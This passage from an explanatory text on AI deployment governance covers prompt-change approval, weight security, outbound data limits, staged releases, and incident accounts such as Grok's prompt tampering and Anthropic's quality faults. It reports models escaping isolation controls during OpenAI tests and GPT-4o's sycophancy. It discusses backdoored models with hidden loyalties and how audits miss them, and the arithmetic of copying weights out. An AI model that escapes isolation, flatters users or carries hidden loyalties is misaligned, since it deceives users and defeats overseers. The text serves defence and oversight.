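1. An engineer submits the new text with a reason and some test results.
2. The permission system computes a hash of the text, a short code that comes out differently if even one character changes.
3. A second person from the team responsible for the prompt reads the change. Both people sign the hash with physical security keys.
4. A deployment program checks that the two signatures come from different people and match the text, then sends the text to the serving machines.
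5. The serving machines refuse a prompt from any other source.
6. The program records both names, the reason, the text and the time in a log.

Signing the hash prevents an engineer from getting a harmless text approved and then swapping in another. It is just as important that the serving machines refuse prompts from other sources, because otherwise anyone who can log in to them can skip the review.

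*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft on protecting advanced models from the most capable government hackers, requires two people for operations on the weights. At least one of them must hold the highest of five levels of staff clearance. The draft suggests enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret key so that neither person can use it alone. It also repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to rotate the duty, because two people who always approve each other's work can more easily collude.

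Approval takes time, and someone who receives 50 proposals a day will read few of them closely, so companies do better to reserve the strictest review for the changes that could do the most harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes extra reviews for some changes to the code around its model weights and security systems. Engineers must sign their changes, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files. Limiting Claude's role in this way is sensible because, as Thiergart and colleagues warn, attackers can write code designed to mislead an AI reviewer.

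Permissions should also expire. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then ends automatically. If an engineer needs the weights for two hours a month, permanent access would let a thief who takes over the engineer's account use it during any of the month's 730 hours. Expiring access limits the thief to those two hours, unless the thief can persuade a second person to approve a new request.

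The people whose actions a log records must not be able to edit it. An operator can immediately send each entry to a store run by a different team, where engineers can add entries but cannot change or delete them. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, anyone who checks the chain will find where an entry was removed. Every few minutes, a separate program can also compare the prompt on each serving machine with the last approved version. This catches changes that never went through the approval system and so never reached its log.

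An emergency route lets one engineer act alone when no second person is available, such as in the middle of the night. The operator can restrict this route to restoring an approved version or switching the service off, so that nobody can use it to introduce new text. Using it should alert several colleagues at once, and someone who wasn't involved should review the case the next working day. If engineers use the emergency route every week, the ordinary route is probably too slow.

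An administrator who can create accounts could use a fake one to approve their own request, so changes to permissions also need a second approval. So do requests from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, and an agent should not approve what another copy of the same model has proposed. Permission schemes now have to withstand software that looks for ways around them, as well as people who do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

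### A prompt, a filter threshold and the weights

The scheme varies by layer because the layers differ in how much harm someone with read access can do and how much an approver can learn by inspecting them. The table gives one reasonable arrangement for a developer that runs its own service.

| | System prompt | Filter threshold | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All staff, and perhaps the public | Safety and serving teams | Serving programs, and people only for a limited time |
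| Propose | Product and policy staff | Safety team and on-call engineers | Training team |
| Approve | Second person from the team responsible for the prompt | Safety specialist who did not propose the change | Two people, one of them from security |
| Deploy | Deployment program | Deployment program | Deployment program, to named machines only |
| One person may do in an emergency | Restore the last approved prompt | Restore the last approved threshold | Restore the last approved model or stop the service |

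A system prompt is written in plain language, so an approver can read all of it. Predicting how a new sentence will affect millions of conversations is harder, so the proposal should include test results. The shop in the earlier example can use a much simpler version of this scheme for its own prompt, in which one employee writes the change and the manager approves it. This would stop a well-meaning employee from making the assistant promise refunds that the shop doesn't give.

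A filter threshold is a single number. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.80. Customers complain about wrongful refusals, and an engineer proposes 0.95. An approver learns almost nothing from reading the new number. A test on 100,000 past requests might show the following:

| Threshold | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
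|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 200 |

The new threshold would stop blocking 700 harmless requests but let through an additional 40 dangerous ones. That may be a good trade for a filter against insults and a terrible one for a filter against help with biological weapons. Whoever approves the change therefore has to understand the danger and should not be a colleague who only wants fewer complaints.

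Nobody can review weights by reading them, so the approver can only check the record of which data and training run produced the file and how the model did in tests, and whether the file's hash matches the one in that record. If the record is false or incomplete, the approval gives little assurance.

### The three Grok incidents

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had three well-documented failures of this kind in 2025. It answers users publicly on the social network X, so many people could see the effects.

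In February an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI had left the prompt open to inspection, and xAI reversed the change after they pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that the system was "working as it should".

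He was right in one respect, because the open prompt let outsiders find the change. But one employee, acting alone, had been able to change a public product's answers, and the company learned of the problem from its users. Babuschkin's explanation that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture doesn't address this, because a permission system should work for new employees too.

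On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. For several hours, the chatbot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists examples, including a question about how often HBO had changed its name. xAI said that the change broke its internal policies and bypassed its existing review process. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company did not explain how the person who made the change had such access or why nobody noticed at first.

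xAI announced three remedies. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. And it would set up a team, on duty round the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, some of them praising Hitler. xAI apologized publicly and blamed an update to the code that supplies the model's instructions, which it said had restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI also put part of the blame on a sentence in the prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that sentence in xAI's published prompt history and did not find it. He called xAI's manual publishing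 process inadequate and recommended a system that publishes each prompt automatically when it goes live.

The table compares the three remedies with the three failures.

| Incident | Stricter review | Published prompts | Round-the-clock team |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: instruction to ignore sources | Would probably have stopped it | Would have exposed it after release, as the open prompt did | Might have missed it, since a missing source is hard to see in a single answer |
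| May: South Africa claims | Would have stopped it only if nobody could get around the review | Would have exposed it only if publication was automatic | Would probably have shortened it, since the answers were plainly off topic |
| July: antisemitic posts | Would have stopped it only if the reviewer saw which old instructions the code brought back | Did not expose the sentence, which was missing from the published history | Should have shortened it, if the team was in place by then |

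The July failure is the most informative of the three because it came after xAI had promised the remedies. xAI had blamed each of the earlier two on an employee acting without permission, but it did not do so this time. A review that covers the prompt file but not the code that assembles the final prompt can miss a fault in an approved change. To catch faults in authorised changes, companies need other methods, such as releasing each change to a few users first.

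Published prompts help guard against changes that the company's own leaders want. Approval by a second employee does little in that case because both employees work for the same boss, while outsiders can object without risking their jobs. In xAI's published files, heise found mostly technical instructions and no sign of influence over content, but even a complete and accurate prompt file would reveal nothing about the weights, filters or adapters. Publication also helps only if people read the prompts. The February line was short and blunt enough for users to spot, whereas a gentler phrase in a prompt of several thousand words might go unnoticed for months.

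Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute for reading a published file. Engadget reports that in May Grok told the broadcaster CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the South Africa claims. In July Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused a user's request for its system prompt. Willison first treated the refusal as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault, and an outsider couldn't tell which explanation was right. He also noted that a prompt another user had extracted could have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

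### Who can reach the weights

A company can replace a bad prompt within minutes, but it can't recover a stolen copy of the weights, which the thief can run without filters or monitoring.

Very few people need a copy of the model's weights. The serving engine and the programs for training, fine-tuning and studying the model's internals have to load them, but the people who use those programs need only the results. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on this difference. They put every system that handles the weights in an isolated part of the network, called a weight enclave, and ban interactive programming inside it. A researcher studying the model writes the code elsewhere, has it tested and signed, and gets back only the output.

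When a developer sells its model through a cloud provider, the question of who may change or copy the model extends to the provider's staff. Amazon, for example, runs Anthropic's models on Bedrock in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic's own approval system doesn't apply there. Anthropic instead requires such partners to use equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access to model deployments.

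Encryption protects a model's weights on disk and on the way to the machine, but the chips need them in readable form during computation. AI chips sit in a host, an ordinary computer that sends them work. On a conventional server, whoever controls the host's software can also read the chips' memory, so a rogue administrator at the cloud provider, or a hacker with the same privileges, could copy the model.

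Newer chips can block the host's access to their memory. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues require, the chip produces an attestation that lets the developer check the machine before sending it the encrypted weights. The chip then blocks the host's access, decrypts the weights and computes with them. It encrypts any data that has to leave before restoring the host's access.

Current products fall short of this design. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, so a flaw there can expose the chip. The makers' security promises also exclude physical attacks by someone who opens the machine. Even if a chip runs only approved code, an attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations to extract data secretly. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require trusting the host's processor. The draft recommends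 pressing chip makers now, because such features take years to develop.

### Security levels and what developers claim

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report sorts attackers by skill and money and defines a security level to match each class. It includes 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

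| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
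| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budget grows a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3 and again between SL4 and SL5, so a company at one level may be far from the next.

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts of its own security. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it claimed protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It cites more than 100 security controls in support of this claim, which does not cover governments that target the company specifically.

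The standard also leaves out what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, a group it defines broadly to include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. These are the same people who use the second-person approval system. Anthropic evidently thinks the system makes theft by one of them harder, but it does not promise to stop them. The standard deals with stealing weights, so meeting it does not guarantee that an insider cannot alter them.

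The SL5 draft of March 2026 describes what the top level might involve. Buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Two cleared people would have to be in the protected zones at all times. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, which implies that none has done so yet. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

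The SL5 network as designed could not run public cloud services, because it has no connection to the outside and serves only the developer's internal work, above all AI systems that do AI research. A developer that wanted paying customers for the same model would have to keep copies in less secure places, and a thief would target those copies instead.

### Limiting outbound traffic

The size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect. A large model can take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), while a prompt is a few kilobytes. If the machines that hold the model can send data out only slowly, a thief who has broken every other defence still needs a long time to copy the weights out.

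time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted outbound rate

Copying a terabyte (8,000 gigabits) out over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for a single server, takes about 2.2 hours. An attacker can start after the security team goes home and finish before midnight. If outbound transfers are limited to 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 100 days, and the team has that long to notice it.

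Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder with control of the machines could change a limit set in software. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025 but called them preliminary. It expected "over time" to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, and did not publish the rates it used. It reported one immediate benefit, that engineers had to find out where all the outbound data was going.

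A thief can shorten the 100 days by rounding the weights before sending them. If the terabyte holds 16-bit numbers, rounding them to 4 bits cuts the file to 250 gigabytes and the time to 25 days, though the model loses some quality. The thief has to run a program next to the weights to round them, which is one reason to allow only signed code there.

The machines also have to send answers to customers. The eight-chip machine described earlier might generate 8,000 tokens a second, which at about 4 bytes of text per token comes to 2.8 gigabytes a day before network overhead. If each machine is limited to 3 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model through a single machine would take 333 days. But a service with 1,000 such machines is allowed to send 3 terabytes a day in total, so an intruder who controls all of them and takes a different piece of the model from each could copy the whole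 file in eight hours. The operator therefore has to monitor the total as well as each machine, and theft is easier to hide among the answers when the service is busier.

Operators can reduce the traffic leaving the enclave, for example by deleting a model's reasoning text there and sending out only the final answer, as the SL5 draft describes. Some large transfers are still necessary, such as when a developer delivers a new model to a cloud provider. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit goes on encrypted physical media. Each such delivery is an exception to the main defence, so it should require the same two-person approval as any other copy of the weights.

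Limits on outbound data do not protect small secrets. A 100-megabyte adapter takes up only about 1 percent of the daily allowance. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the research methods that improve models, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. The limits also do not stop an insider from changing the weights in place.

### The argument about hidden loyalties

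In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a few insiders at a developer could give a widely used model a hidden loyalty, so that it served one person or group while behaving normally for nearly everyone else. Coups have needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems did much of that work, plotters would need far fewer people.

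The argument has four main premises: training can give a model behaviour that appears only in certain situations; a small number of people can influence that training; governments, armies and companies will give copies of the same model real responsibilities, so one alteration takes effect in many places; and the usual tests before release will miss the alteration. Davidson and colleagues add that the danger grows as AI systems take over AI research, because fewer people then see how a model is made, and because a disloyal model can pass its loyalty on to its successors.

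The first premise has good experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared and found that later safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Evidence also supports the claim about tests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), auditors who could only question a model mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data did better.

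These experiments planted narrow behaviour. A loyalty that could help someone seize power would have to guide the model through situations its makers had not foreseen, while staying hidden from engineers who examine strange answers every day. The broader the loyalty, the more chances engineers would have to notice it. The plotters would also have to trust a system they couldn't fully test without exposing themselves. No public evidence shows that anyone has planted such a loyalty in a commercial model.

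Competition among developers also offers some protection against a disloyal model, because customers can compare models or use one to check another. This helps less if one company pulls far ahead or if governments buy from a single supplier. A disloyal model is dangerous only to the extent that people let it act without supervision. A compromised model can do much less harm to an army that keeps human officers in command of its weapons. But to keep that safeguard, governments would have to forgo the speed and savings of automation.

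The coup scenario therefore rests on guesses about future uses of AI, and its probability is hard to estimate. But the approval process is already weak, because approvers can't read a model's weights and question-and-answer tests don't reliably reveal a narrow loyalty. The same weakness would let an employee make a model favour a company or a politician, so a developer has reason to want a better check even if it doubts the coup scenario.

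Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards inside and outside the developer. Developers would strengthen their security, publish rules for how their models should behave, and have auditors look for secret loyalties. They would also share access to their strongest systems so that no small group has exclusive use of them. Governments would avoid depending on one supplier and forbid the use of AI to seize power. Protecting employees who report wrongdoing would also help, since those who work close to a training run are the most likely to notice if something is strange about it.

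Second-person approval belongs on this list only if it covers training. A developer that guards the finished weights but lets one researcher add training data alone has left that researcher an easier way to change the model. Each addition to the data and each training run needs an owner, an approver and an entry in a log that neither of them can edit. These rules would make it hard for one researcher to act alone, but they would do much less to stop a chief executive who chooses the approvers, can dismiss them and controls the team that keeps the log.

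In that case, only people outside the company can check its leaders. They would need to see the training data and the approval records, and probably run their own tests on the weights. Developers have reason to resist, because those records contain the research methods they most want to keep from competitors, and each outside auditor could reveal them.

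## Releasing a change, noticing a fault and undoing it

Two people can approve a change and both be wrong about its effects. An instruction that makes a coding assistant less wordy may also make its code worse, and a faster way of choosing tokens may fail on only one type of chip. Operators therefore release changes in stages, check for problems and keep the previous version so they can go back to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of cases in which this process failed.

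### Releasing in stages

To replace version A of a prompt, a model or a piece of serving software with version B, an operator can take these steps:

1. Engineers run A and B on the same test tasks, on every type of chip that will serve B. People who know the model well also spend time using B.
2. The team writes down which results would stop the release, before it has seen any.
3. The gateway sends a small share of live traffic, say 1 per cent, to B. It assigns whole accounts rather than single requests, so that no conversation switches versions halfway through.
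4. The team compares these accounts with a similar group that used A during the same hours. Last week's figures are a poor substitute, because people ask different things from week to week.
5. If B does well, the team raises its share in steps, for example to 5, 25 and 100 per cent, and waits at each step for slower faults to appear.
6. The operator keeps A ready to load until B has carried the full traffic for some time.

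Engineers call the small first group a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas, and the waiting time a soak period. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT. A candidate model goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety checks. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

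An operator can restore an old prompt almost at once, but going back to old weights means loading a very large file onto each replica in turn while the others handle the traffic. If two changes go out on the same day and answers get worse, engineers don't know which to withdraw, so it helps to release one change at a time.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Model answers vary, so a small test can miss real damage. If version A succeeds on a share p of tasks and version B on a share q, the number of trials that each version needs is roughly

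trials = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a test of two equally good versions will give a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For success rates of 80 and 77 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 trials per version.

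| Success rate falls from 80 per cent to | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 290 |
| 77 per cent | 2,900 |
| 79 per cent | 25,600 |

A test set of 500 tasks would detect a fall in the pass rate from 80 to 77 per cent only about one time in five. Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because the comparison can ignore tasks that both pass or both fail. If the versions disagree on only 10 per cent of tasks, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the same drop.

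Live traffic supplies plenty of requests, but the operator rarely knows which answers were good. A service that gives a million answers a day might send 1 per cent of them through the canary. If users rate one answer in a hundred, the canary collects 100 ratings a day and needs 29 days to reach 2,900. Operators can watch more frequent signs, such as how often people ask for a new answer or give up, but each added measure makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5 per cent level, a harmless change has a 64 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm, and a team that sees many false alarms will start to ignore them.

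### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger sample doesn't help if the team measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training, so the model learned to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often like answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

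Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the new version.

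The company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous model. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

A New York Times investigation into the same release, as summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, describes a clearer warning. It reports that the version, known inside the company as "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers gave priority to the engagement figures. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. The internal messages that could settle this are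 not public, but on both accounts people who had used the model had doubts, and the company overruled them because of the A/B test.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. It later added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when the A/B test looks good. This gives a small group of testers more power, and they will sometimes hold back a good update because of a vague impression. That seems acceptable, since users lose little by waiting a few weeks for a better chatbot. OpenAI also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

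### What a pinned version fixes

A business that builds on a model can partly avoid such surprises by pinning, which means naming one exact version in every request. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will stay the same for as long as the ID exists. Since the 4.6 generation, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, is a fixed version, but for some older models such a name, like claude-sonnet-4-5, is an alias for the most recent dated version.

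The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic tells customers that if a pinned model starts to behave differently, an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause. Of the ten layers that shape an answer, pinning therefore fixes only the weights and, depending on what "configuration" includes, perhaps the number format. Filters, routing, hardware and most of the surrounding software can still change. In an application such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the system prompt and the default reasoning effort can also change under the same model ID.

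Customers can also lose settings they used to control. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and top-p among the settings that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects. A shop that relied on a low temperature for consistent answers now has to ask for consistency in its prompt.

OpenAI has offered customers a partial way to notice changes to the system running a pinned model. The system fingerprint, returned with an answer, is a short code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings. OpenAI says the code changes when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers or when the customer changes the request settings. Microsoft offers the same field on Azure for the same purpose. A new fingerprint shows that something changed but not what, and the customer has to trust the provider to report it. Outside tests for substituted models do not require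 that trust.

Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the version. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw previews after about two weeks. OpenAI may shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons, and a government order could too. It gave users of GPT-5 six months, until 11 December 2026, but users of GPT-4.1 three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI does not explain the difference in its list of retirements.

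After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. According to Microsoft, customers with standard deployments can choose whether a deployment moves to each new default version automatically, moves only when its current version retires, or stays on that version and stops working when it retires. The last option suits a hospital or bank that would rather have no answer than one from a model it hasn't tested.

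The notice period can be short for a small business. If the shop's parcel assistant has 200 conversations a day and splits them evenly between the old model and its replacement, it needs 29 days, almost half of the 60, to collect 2,900 for each. The shop may then have to rewrite its prompt and test again. Anthropic emails retirement notices only to active users of the model on its own API, so a customer who uses Claude through a cloud provider has to look up the date.

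### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

In late summer 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse, although the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual technical detail. Anthropic was serving Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and two of the faults affected only Google's chips, known as TPUs.

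| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September, complete by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

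The first fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing servers for conversations of up to a million tokens, and its router began sending some short requests to them. Those servers gave worse answers, for reasons Anthropic did not explain. At first the error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, which sent many more short requests to the long-conversation servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

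About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The router tends to keep a conversation on the same server, so a user whose first message was misrouted was likely to get poor answers to later ones too. Other users noticed nothing, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

An overall quality measure can miss a fault like this, as the sample-size formula shows. Suppose that the success rate is 80 per cent on the right servers and 60 per cent on the wrong ones. If the wrong servers receive 0.8 per cent of requests, the average falls by 0.16 points, and detecting that takes about a million trials per version. If they receive 16 per cent, the average falls by 3.2 points, and 2,600 trials per version are enough. But comparing the two groups of servers directly, using the same short requests, would take only about 80 trials on each.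 Continuous tests on every group of live servers are therefore far more sensitive than one average for the whole service.

The routing error also affected customers of other clouds, though fewer of them. On Amazon Bedrock it peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. The fix was in place on Google's cloud by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September, two weeks after it was first released. Anthropic can't enter the accounts in which Bedrock runs Claude, which may explain part of the delay. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described the fault as resolved, a week before the rollout was complete on Anthropic's own service.

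The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up the service sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic withdrew the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The fault did not affect customers of other clouds.

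The third fault went back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround. The fault arose because different steps used different levels of precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4009, which rounds to about 0.4004 at 16 bits. One step calculates the highest probability at 32 bits and gets 0.4009. The next step keeps only tokens that are at least that likely, but it uses the rounded value of 0.4004 for the best token and so drops it.

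In late August 2025 engineers corrected the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a compiler error. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method should have made mistakes only among the least likely ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic went back to an exact method, which had a smaller performance penalty than it used to.

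### Why the 2025 faults took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until the end of the month. Its pre-release tests included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups. The benchmarks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, such as a bad token, and can still complete the task. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance.

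Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis as well. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it kept the engineers from freely searching recent answers for bad ones to reproduce. They depended on examples that users chose to send or post in public. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating such reports without weakening the limits.

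Privacy explains only part of the delay, because a company can run its own test questions on live servers without reading anyone's conversations. Anthropic has since promised to do this continuously. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. A check that compared the approximate method with an exact one would have avoided the noise of benchmarks that score whole answers, but it would have caught the error only if it included one of the batch sizes that triggered it. In the same article, Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three types of chip was worth the slower development and the effect on customers.

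Complaints alone are hard to interpret, because some appear even when nothing has changed. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's engineers investigated similar reports about Codex, the company's coding tool. They found several small faults and changes in behaviour that new features had encouraged, but no single large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

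Anthropic had a second series of quality problems in March and April 2026. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products and did not affect the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed much shorter waits at medium effort but slightly worse results, which the company accepted. Claude Code displayed a message about the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Many then complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called its earlier decision the wrong trade-off.

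The second change, on 26 March, affected conversations left idle for more than an hour. By then the stored results from processing the conversation had expired, so the service would have to process all of it again. To make resuming faster and cheaper, Anthropic decided to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the conversation resumed. A programming error repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept changing the text, so the stored results no longer matched it. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

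This error got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them hid the error in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the error on 10 April. When it later ran its own review tool on the faulty code, with enough surrounding code included, the tool found the error using Claude Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6.

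Some customers regularly return to idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A test plan based on how the developer's own staff use a product can miss habits like this.

The third change, released on 16 April with Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor, was a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3 per cent worse with the instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Anthropic did not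 publish the number of tasks in that evaluation or say whether the 3 per cent meant percentage points. If it did, and if the success rate was near 80 per cent, a test of a few hundred tasks would usually have missed the drop.

The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to add soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable, and to have more of its staff use the public version. These promises suggest that it did not take these steps consistently before, even though it had used canary groups for its infrastructure in 2025.

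Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, though the company had stated in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Less reasoning both shortens the wait and frees chips, so outsiders can't tell from the result which of the two mattered more to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged its infrastructure was stretched at busy hours but insisted that the faults had specific technical causes. Nothing published so far contradicts that explanation, but the company damaged its credibility by at first implying, as Nolan describes, that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It published its full account on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

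### An outside audit of 6,852 session files

Claude Code stores session records on the user's computer, so heavy users could check for a decline in quality themselves. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April and finds that Claude had become much more likely to edit files without reading them first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* identifies the author as Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD.

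| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
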